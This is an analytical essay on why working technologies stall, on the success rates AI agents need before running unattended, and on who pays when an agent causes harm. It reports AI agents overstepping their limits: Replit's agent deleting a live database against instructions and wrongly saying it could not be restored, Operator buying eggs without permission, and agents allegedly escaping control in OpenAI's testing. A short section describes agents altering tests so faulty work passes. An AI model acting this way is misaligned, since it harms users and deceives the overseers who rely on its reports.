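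The General Accounting Office, the congressional watchdog, found in *General Aviation* (2001) that most measures of the industry had declined before the Act and improved after it. It considered the Act the most significant contributor to the manufacturing recovery, but also credited the strong economy and the growing popularity of shared ownership. The journalist Warwick (1996) had also named economic recovery and new models as causes, alongside the Act. The number of active pilots kept falling until 1998, which suggests that demand was weak for reasons the Act did not address.

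By 2000 the industry had regained only about a ninth of the annual shipments it had lost since 1978. Liability could still explain more than a ninth of the decline, because the Act left manufacturers liable for every new aircraft during its first 18 years, and some customers had gone elsewhere in the meantime, for example to planes they built at home from kits.

Those substitutes made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews found that homebuilt planes had higher accident and fatality rates than factory-built ones. The factory-built fleet also aged as fewer owners bought new planes, and they estimated that this raised its accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. If they are right, making manufacturers pay for accidents led to some additional accidents by keeping people in older or homemade aircraft.

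*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the Act's age limit as a natural experiment to study a second effect. When an aircraft turned 18, its design stayed the same, but its owner could no longer count on the manufacturer to pay if it crashed. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the probability of an accident then fell by about 13.6 per cent. Helland and Tabarrok attribute the fall to owners and pilots taking more care when they bore more of the cost. Because the manufacturers no longer controlled these old planes, the study measures only how users responded. It does not estimate how much the threat of lawsuits had improved the design of new aircraft, and that improvement could outweigh the gain from users' extra care.

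### Self-driving cars

In 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a desert race for driverless cars. The best vehicle covered about 7 miles of a roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles completed a similar course the next year. Google started a driverless car project in 2009, and in 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of its cars. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, did not open a service without safety drivers to the general public until October 2020, fifteen years after the successful desert race, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

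Legal permission explains little of that wait, because Arizona required very little of companies that wanted to run driverless cars. For much of the time, the cars weren't good enough. A car can finish a demonstration without encountering a fallen power line or a police officer directing traffic, but a taxi service will encounter both. Waymo then had to show itself and the public that its cars handled such events reliably, which takes millions of miles because serious crashes are rare.

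California was stricter than Arizona and required separate permits for testing, driverless operation and paid rides. In August 2023 it allowed both Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

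Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report about the crash with a federal agency. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. The accident clearly damaged Cruise, but General Motors might have stopped funding it anyway because of the expense.

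Waymo kept its permits and continued to drive on the same streets. By late 2025 it was carrying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, with roughly 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo produced these figures itself, and the human benchmark requires judgement because people don't report many minor crashes. Serious injuries are less likely to go unreported, and a difference this large would remain even if the benchmark were fairly inaccurate. The mileage was too small for a firm comparison of deaths, since American drivers are involved in only about one fatality per 80 million miles. Despite the low crash rate, Waymo recalled its software over a specific fault in December 2025, after cars had illegally passed stopped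 school buses.

### Choosing cases because they stalled

Sedasys, MYCIN and light aircraft are well known because something went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often an obstacle stops a working technology. Suppose that 200 new medical devices meet organised opposition from doctors and 20 fail, while another 200 meet no opposition and 20 also fail. Anyone who studies only the 20 opposed failures will find opposition in every case, even though it made no difference to the failure rate. The government collection that includes Sedasys has this weakness because it takes its failures from published articles and lists a root cause for each. The Sedasys entry gives the root cause as "no market demand" and lists the profession's opposition and a safety restriction on the dose under that heading.

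Comparisons within a case are more informative, though each has gaps. Canada and the European Union had both approved Sedasys by 2010, three years before the United States, yet the company abandoned the business altogether. American rules can explain the failure only if the company depended on American sales, which is plausible given how many colonoscopies Americans have. Cruise and Waymo faced the same regulators in the same city, so Cruise's suspension had more to do with its own conduct and cars than with a general barrier to driverless taxis. Helland and Tabarrok's comparison is the cleanest, because the law fixed the age at which liability ended, but they measured accidents, so their result cannot show how much liability had reduced production.

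"It worked" also meant something different in each case, and often something quite limited.

| Technology | Where it had worked | What wider use required |
|---|---|---|
| Sedasys | Two procedures at eight sites, mostly on healthy adults | Faster turnover, deeper sedation and rescue without an anaesthetist on site |
| MYCIN | Written summaries of ten meningitis cases | Quick answers on a ward, links to laboratory data and regular updates |
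| Light aircraft | Decades of ordinary flying | No new technical ability |
| Self-driving cars in 2005 | A desert course closed to traffic | City streets with pedestrians, roadworks and other drivers |

Only light aircraft had been shown to work in the setting where people wanted to use them. In the other cases, developers still had technical work to do, so friction did not cause the whole delay. Similarly, if an AI agent passes a benchmark but fails to find users, it may have met a legal or commercial obstacle, or the benchmark may have left out the hard part of the job.

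The four histories also vary in how long the barrier lasted. Stanford had a more convenient program in its cancer clinic within three years of giving up on MYCIN. Congress acted 16 years after aircraft production peaked, and self-driving cars took about as long to get from driving in the desert to carrying paying passengers. The first barrier gave way to a redesign, the second to a new law, and the third to better technology with a long safety record.

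Companies also had to keep paying for these technologies during the delays. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, funded self-driving cars for more than a decade before the cars carried many paying customers. Johnson & Johnson gave up on Sedasys about 18 months after the first hospitals began using it, while the rule requiring an anaesthesia professional on site was still in force.

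## How reliable an agent must be to work unattended

It makes financial sense to stop checking an AI agent's work once its mistakes cost less than the checks do. Comparing these two costs, as with the insurance clerk's time and a wrong payment, gives a minimum success rate for other tasks too. For many tasks that minimum is 99 per cent or higher, but the best-known measurements of AI agents show what they can do 50 or 80 per cent of the time.

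### The break-even success rate

Let p be the probability that the agent does a task correctly, L the average loss from an error nobody catches, and c the cost of a human check. Assume for now that the check catches every error. Without checks, the owner loses (1 − p)L per task on average. With checks, the owner pays c every time. Unattended work is cheaper only if

(1 − p)L < c, or p > 1 − c/L.

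If a check costs 20 dollars and an uncaught error costs 2,000, skipping the check saves money only if the agent succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. If the error costs 200,000 dollars, the agent must succeed more than 99.99 per cent of the time. An agent that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time meets the first requirement but not the second. On the second task, its unchecked errors would cost an average of 200 dollars each time, ten times the price of a check.

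METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some tasks need a success rate of 98 per cent or more to be worth automating, particularly where reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify. In the formula, 98 per cent corresponds to a loss, L, of 50 times the cost of a check. L counts only the owner's losses, so it also depends on who has to pay when an agent harms someone else.

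Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a share d of them, it saves d(1 − p)L on average, and the threshold becomes 1 − c/(dL). For the 2,000-dollar task, a check that misses half the errors lowers the threshold from 99 to 98 per cent because the check is worth less, even though the agent is no safer. At exactly 98 per cent, the owner loses an average of 40 dollars a task with or without the check.

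Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. If errors drop from one in ten tasks to one in a thousand, reviewers have less reason to stay alert and may start approving work without reading it. The firm would then be paying for reviews that catch few of the remaining errors.

Cheap checks, by contrast, raise the success rate an agent needs before skipping them saves money. If automatic tests cost 10 cents per task and catch every 2,000-dollar error, the agent would have to succeed more than 99.995 per cent of the time. Tests like these let coding agents run for longer without a person's approval.

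### Rare and severe errors

A few very expensive errors can account for most of the average loss. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent had instructions forbidding this, and uses the case as an example of an agent that did well in its developer's internal assessments and then failed in use.

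Suppose 99 out of every 100 errors an agent makes cost 100 dollars each and the other costs a million. The average error then costs about 10,100 dollars. If checking a task costs 20 dollars, the agent must succeed 99.8 per cent of the time before it is worth leaving unattended. An owner who has seen only the small errors would put the threshold at 80 per cent. This mistake is easy to make, because after 30 errors there is about a 74 per cent chance that the owner has seen none of the expensive ones.

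An owner can also reduce the loss from an error without improving the agent. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. If a backup reduces the loss from an error from $200,000 to $2,000, the required success rate falls from 99.99 to 99 per cent. Sandboxes and restricted permissions also reduce losses, but they limit what the agent can do.

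### Why long tasks are harder

An agent that is reliable enough for a short task may not be reliable enough for a long one. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose the agent has the same small chance of ruining the task in every minute, with length measured by how long a person would take. If T50 is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

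p(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

With a T50 of ten hours, the agent succeeds at 71 per cent of five-hour tasks, 50 per cent of ten-hour tasks and 25 per cent of twenty-hour tasks. These figures come from a constant-hazard model, which assumes that the risk of failure per minute neither rises nor falls as the task goes on.

Solving for t gives T50 × log₂(1/p) as the length of the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate p. The 80 per cent horizon is about 0.32 of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about 0.0145 of it. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours therefore reaches 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person less than nine minutes.

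METR measures these horizons by giving agents tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve of success rate against the time a human expert needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the 50 per cent horizon is 40 hours, Ord's model implies horizons of about 13 hours at 80 per cent success and 35 minutes at 99 per cent.

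METR first put the horizons of GPT-5, an earlier model, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The ratio of the second horizon to the first is 0.18, well below Ord's 0.32, which would have given an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes. GPT-5 therefore failed on short tasks more often than the constant-hazard model predicts from its 50 per cent horizon.

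The gap grows at higher success rates. Ord's model gives GPT-5 a 99 per cent horizon of two minutes, while a curve of METR's type through the same two measurements gives about half a minute. Neither figure is a measurement, and even the 80 per cent horizon depends partly on METR's choice of curve, which has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom of the range separately.

Differences between tasks probably explain part of the mismatch. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks, rather than two thirds.

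An owner who can tell which tasks the agent always gets right might let it do those unattended. But six successes in a row are weak evidence that it always gets a task right, because an agent that fails 39 per cent of the time would still succeed in all six attempts about one time in twenty.

Making tasks shorter may not help as much as Ord's model suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the AI barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rose steadily outside that range. Under the constant hazard in Ord's model, cutting a 30-minute task to 3 minutes should remove about nine tenths of the failures when failures are rare, but Fithian's curve suggests a much smaller gain.

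### How far to trust the horizons

METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). The November update added longer tasks, which should help, but measuring a horizon of a working week still depends on the part of the scale that is hardest to measure.

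The uncertainty was already large for earlier models. METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes this wide range to the model having nearly saturated the benchmark. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human timings could also shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it hardly affected their growth rate.

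METR's tasks are tidier than most work, which is a larger problem for someone deciding whether to trust an agent. The tasks are self-contained and have clear results that software can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

Data from inside AI companies support this. Agents working on OpenAI's research without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which covers OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a constant chance of failing per hour would complete about 95 per cent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents may not all have used the latest model, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. They also failed at 75 per cent of complex coding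 tasks on inference (the running of trained models).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80 per cent success. It extrapolates METR's trend to a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models.

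The 26.7-hour figure is reconstructed from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratio means little. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Even so, a firm that wants 99 per cent reliability would do better to start from its own records than from METR's chart.

### Proving that an agent is good enough

An owner who knows the required success rate still has to find out whether the agent meets it. If the agent's true error rate is q, its chance of completing n independent tasks without an error is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when qn is about 3, so about 3/q tasks without an error are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below q.

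The owner needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that the agent's error rate is below 1 per cent. If the agent fails once, the owner needs about 470 trials in total, with no further failure. METR says it does not report 99 per cent horizons because it would also need roughly 300 tasks for each range of task lengths. It adds that far fewer than 1 per cent of those tasks could be faulty. If 2 per cent had the wrong answer on file, even a perfect agent would appear to fail more than 1 per cent of the time.

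The table applies the threshold, Ord's model and the trial rule to a task that costs 20 dollars to check. The third column assumes a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Success rate needed | Longest task at that rate, in human working time | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 90% | 6 hours | 30 |
| $2,000 | 99% | 35 minutes | 300 |
| $20,000 | 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3,000 |
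| $200,000 | 99.99% | 21 seconds | 30,000 |

The threshold allows an error rate of c/L, so the owner needs 3L/c trials to prove that the agent meets it. At c dollars per check, these trials cost 3L, or three times the loss from a single error. That is 6,000 dollars for the 2,000-dollar error and 600,000 dollars for the 200,000-dollar one. A firm that already checks every task gets this evidence as a by-product, but it has to keep checking until it has enough trials. At 50 tasks a day, that would take six working days for the 2,000-dollar error and more than two years for the 200,000-dollar one.

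The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Three hundred nearly identical claims provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials, because an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle them all correctly. The agent may fail on a kind of claim that comes up only twice a year, so the trials may not include it. Self-driving cars needed millions of miles of testing for much the same reason.

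Updating the model restarts the count of clean trials, because the earlier trials were of a different system. Teams that build agents have found that a new version may succeed more often on average and still fail at something the old one did correctly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so an owner who wanted 30,000 clean trials of each version before the next one arrived would need about 200 a day. The owner can stay with the old version only while the developer keeps it available. When METR revised its tasks, it could not retest some older models because they were no longer public.

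Owners can save time by running the new version on old cases with known answers. This works well for reading documents or assessing claims, but less well for an agent that sends messages or changes records, because a recorded case cannot show how people and other software would have responded to a different action.

### What the Princeton tests found

A high average success rate leaves out much of what an owner needs to know. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

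Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its answer. They sorted the results into four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | Meaning | Result for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, each time | Little improvement, and smaller models were often at least as consistent |
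| Robustness | It copes with faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models handled faults and formats well, but many were still sensitive to wording |
| Predictability | Its confidence indicates whether it is right | Better calibrated, but on GAIA no better at telling right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety | It breaks few rules and does little harm when it does | Fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

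To measure consistency, the researchers scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1. One that approves a refund correctly in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that does so in three out of five scores 0.04. Scores were low across all the models. Across the five runs, agents varied the order of their actions more than the kinds of action they took. Even an agent with a 3 per cent chance of error on each of five independent runs would get all five right only about 86 per cent of the time.

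Calibration and discrimination, the two parts of predictability, are easy to confuse. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80 per cent confidence is right about 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the answers that turn out to be right. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence on every task and is right on 80 per cent of them is well calibrated, but its owner can't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

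An agent can do some work unattended before it reaches the overall threshold if it has good discrimination, meaning that it is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong, each check costs $20, and each missed error costs $2,000. Checking everything costs $20,000, and checking nothing costs $100,000. If 45 of the 50 errors are among the 200 answers in which the agent is least confident, the owner can check those 200 for $4,000 and lose $10,000 on the five remaining errors, for a total of $14,000. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the same 200 checks catch only about ten errors, and the total is about $84,000.

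Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Their overall score may understate progress for some uses, because an agent loses points for reaching the right answer by a different route each time, which might matter to an auditor but would not matter to many customers.

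The overall score also leaves out safety, for the good reason that averaging could hide a rare disaster behind good results elsewhere. But a reader who looks only at that score would miss that safety was one of the areas that clearly improved, with newer models breaking fewer rules.

The study has other limits. Twenty-six customer-service tasks are too few to detect rare failures, and the researchers used a language model to judge violations. They tested agents with one software setup per benchmark, and a better setup might have produced steadier results. None of the 15 models is among the strongest available in late 2026.

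### When agents cheat

An agent can cheat by getting a task marked as done in a way its owner would not accept. In METR's tests, software and people flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. An owner who counts clean trials needs to take similar care, because counting a run that only looks successful makes the agent seem more reliable than it is.

Cheating can also make checks less effective. If a coding agent changes a test so that faulty code passes, the test no longer catches the fault. In the formula, this lowers d as well as p. The owner would then need a check that the agent cannot alter, or a person who looks at more than the test result.

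### Whether capability brings reliability with it

Reliability is worth measuring separately because two agents with the same average accuracy can behave very differently. One may fail on a recognisable group of tasks, which its owner can pass to a person, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A sufficiently capable agent might make the separate measurement unnecessary, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can correctly report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks.

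They also expect researchers to keep publishing harder benchmarks, so that models remain short of perfect accuracy. This is less convincing for a business with a fixed task, because a harder benchmark does not make a claim for spoiled food any harder. Better models could bring the error rate on such claims close to zero, and consistency would then come with accuracy. This objection is weaker for open-ended work, because owners tend to give a better agent longer and more difficult jobs.

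The evidence is mixed. In the Princeton tests, the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules, which supports the objection. But when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

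METR's horizons suggest that reliability follows capability after a delay. Its 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher success rates. Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months. If that continues and the hazard is constant, agents will reach 99 per cent success on tasks of a given length about 22 months after they first reach 50 per cent, and 99.99 per cent after nearly four years. GPT-5's results imply a longer delay of about 29 months for 99 per cent. These estimates are for METR's tidy software tasks. Even after the delay, an owner facing a 200,000-dollar error would need 30,000 trials without a failure to confirm that the agent had reached the threshold.

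## Who pays when an agent causes harm

An owner who does not have to pay for an agent's errors can save money by leaving the agent unattended, even if it is fairly unreliable. Who has to pay depends on the law and on the contracts between the companies involved.

### One payment, four possible payers

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to pay bills for small businesses. One company developed the model, and another built the payments agent on top of it. A bakery, one of the bookkeeper's clients, asks the agent to pay 50,000 dollars for an oven. A fraudster has sent a forged email with new bank details for the supplier, and the agent wires the money to the account in the email. The fraudster legally owes the money back but has disappeared. The bakery still owes the supplier, so it bears the loss unless it can make the bookkeeper, the agent builder or the model developer pay.

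Under the law of negligence, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, leaving out the precaution is negligent when

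B < PL.

The bookkeeper could have phoned the supplier, at a number already on file, when the bank details changed. Suppose the call costs 10 dollars and one such change in a thousand is a fraud that the agent misses. The expected loss, PL, is then 50 dollars, so skipping the call was negligent. For a payment to an account the supplier has used for years, the chance of a missed fraud might be one in 100,000. PL is then 50 cents, and skipping the call is reasonable. If the call would stop only some frauds, only the losses it prevents should count.

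This is close to the break-even rule for human checks, except that L now includes other people's losses. Negligence law gives the bookkeeper a reason to count the bakery's 50,000 dollars as its own loss. Courts seldom do the arithmetic and usually ask what a reasonable person would have done. Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer can't use its agent's unpredictability as an excuse, because the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and published incidents have made this kind foreseeable.

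The bakery would have more trouble suing the builder or the developer. In most American states, the economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship, such as that between an accountant and a client.

Strict liability makes a party pay even if it was careful. It differs from negligence in who pays for the errors that remain after every worthwhile check. Suppose a bookkeeper's agent saves $2 of a clerk's time per payment, but those errors cost an average of $2.50 per payment. Under negligence, a careful bookkeeper owes nothing for them, so it uses the agent and its clients bear the $2.50. Under strict liability, it would lose 50 cents on each payment and go back to clerks. The clients would be safer only if the clerks' mistakes cost less on average than the agent's.

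Product liability is a form of strict liability for companies that make or sell defective products. Haykel (2025) writes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that American courts usually classify stand-alone software as a service, which keeps it outside these rules. Even if a court treated the agent as a product, the bakery would probably lose, because product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not money sent to the wrong account.

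An employer also has to pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it supervised them well. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be an employee or a defendant. A court could still treat the agent's conduct as the bookkeeper's own. The bookkeeper would then owe the bakery the money if a human clerk would have been at fault for making the same payment.

Contracts can change these results. In *Agentic AI*, the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) describes the usual terms for business software. The supplier provides the software "as is", excludes liability for lost profits and lost data, and limits any other liability to the fees the customer paid. The firm gives the example of an agent that wrongly authorises a payment. Under these terms, if the bookkeeper pays the builder 3,000 dollars a year, it can recover at most 3,000 of the 50,000 dollars. Clifford Chance sells advice on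 such contracts, so it has a reason to emphasise how little customers can recover, but the terms it describes are common. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users limited its liability to the greater of 100 dollars and a year's payments.

| Rule | Who probably bears the 50,000 dollars |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The bookkeeper if it skipped a worthwhile check, otherwise the bakery |
| Strict liability for whoever deploys the agent | The bookkeeper, however careful it was |
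| Product liability | The bakery, because the rules do not cover lost money |
| Employer's responsibility, if a court applies it to agents | The bookkeeper, if a clerk would have been at fault |
| Usual supplier's contract | Whichever of the bookkeeper and the bakery the other rules select, less at most 3,000 dollars from the builder |

The model developer does not appear in the table, but it could still have to pay if its model caused a physical injury to a stranger, because its contracts bind only the people who agreed to them.

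### Air Canada and Workday

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days after travelling. He bought full-price tickets, and the airline then refused the discount because its rules required him to apply before the trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument in February 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

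*Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an action by an agent. Lawyers still cite it as an example of a deployer's responsibility, as Blycha and colleagues did in late 2026. The case would help the bakery, because the bookkeeper could hardly blame its own software.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the software's supplier can also be liable. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for jobs at many companies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, meaning someone who acts on their behalf. This theory relies on American employment law, which treats an employer's agents as employers, so it may not extend to the supplier of an AI agent that sends money to a fraudster.

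In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join an age discrimination claim against Workday. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

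Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined the case. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and lack of replies from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison is sound, it weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections. The court has not yet ruled on the comparison or on whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

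Employers can't count on the AI supplier being sued instead of them. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product for liability purposes if it goes on sale or into service after 8 December 2026. The preamble, printed in *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), lists AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud among the software covered. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another company developed it.

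A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer may have to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link too difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available.

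Manufacturers usually aren't liable for defects that arise after sale, but they are if the defect comes from a software update they control. A contract can't take away the victim's rights. These rules would make it considerably harder for a company to avoid liability if its agent controlled a home's heating and let the pipes freeze.

The directive would not help the bakery. It compensates people, not companies, for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and it excludes purely financial losses. It also excludes data used for work, so it would not cover a business database like the one Replit's agent deleted. Victims in such cases have to rely on contracts or national negligence law.

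A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have made negligence claims easier. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. It could have helped the bakery in a country whose negligence law already covers lost money.

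In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems but does not give victims a general right to compensation. In an interview, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

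### California's case against OpenAI

A company can also face liability for agents it has never released. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents were involved and that the intrusion lasted two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

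Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. The company also objected that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

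The case relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so it may not settle what an ordinary victim could claim. The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI companies for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each company, the penalties would total only $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted every misleading statement or every person misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money and give up profits from the alleged violations, and to end the practices. An order to end them could restrict how OpenAI runs agents internally, which might matter more to the company than a fine.

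### Will liability stop deployment?

The argument that liability will limit the deployment of capable agents has four premises: the potential liability is large, nobody can predict it, it falls on the party that decides whether to deploy the agent, and that party can pay.

The amount at stake is often small. OpenAI's early agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, and Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline less than $1,000. Physical harm is more expensive. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot software and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Small losses can also add up because the same agent serves many people. If the bookkeeper's agent accepted similar forged emails for 400 clients and lost $50,000 for each, the total would be $20 million. An error by an agent that screens job applications could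 similarly affect millions of applicants.

There is better evidence that the exposure is hard to predict. Almost four years after Mobley sued, nobody knows whether Workday owes anything, and the company has disputed whether California's civil rights law applies. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called that argument "odd" because it could expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states.

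Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 share prospectus that it could face large and unpredictable claims if its agents caused harm while acting for users, and it was unsure how far its contracts would protect it (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*). The prospectus also mentions the risk that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A company selling shares has to disclose such risks, so these passages are weak evidence of how likely those risks are. Anthropic kept selling agents while giving these warnings, so the uncertainty did not stop their release.

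Liability only sometimes falls on the party whose decisions affect the risk of harm. A bookkeeping firm that uses an agent decides whether the agent may send money without approval, and the firm usually has to pay for the loss if that decision was careless. This gives it a reason to require approvals or keep payments away from the agent. The model developer decides how much to spend on making the model resistant to forged emails, but it probably pays nothing when a forged email fools the agent. Liability therefore gives the developer little reason to spend more, unless customers refuse to buy because they would be liable.

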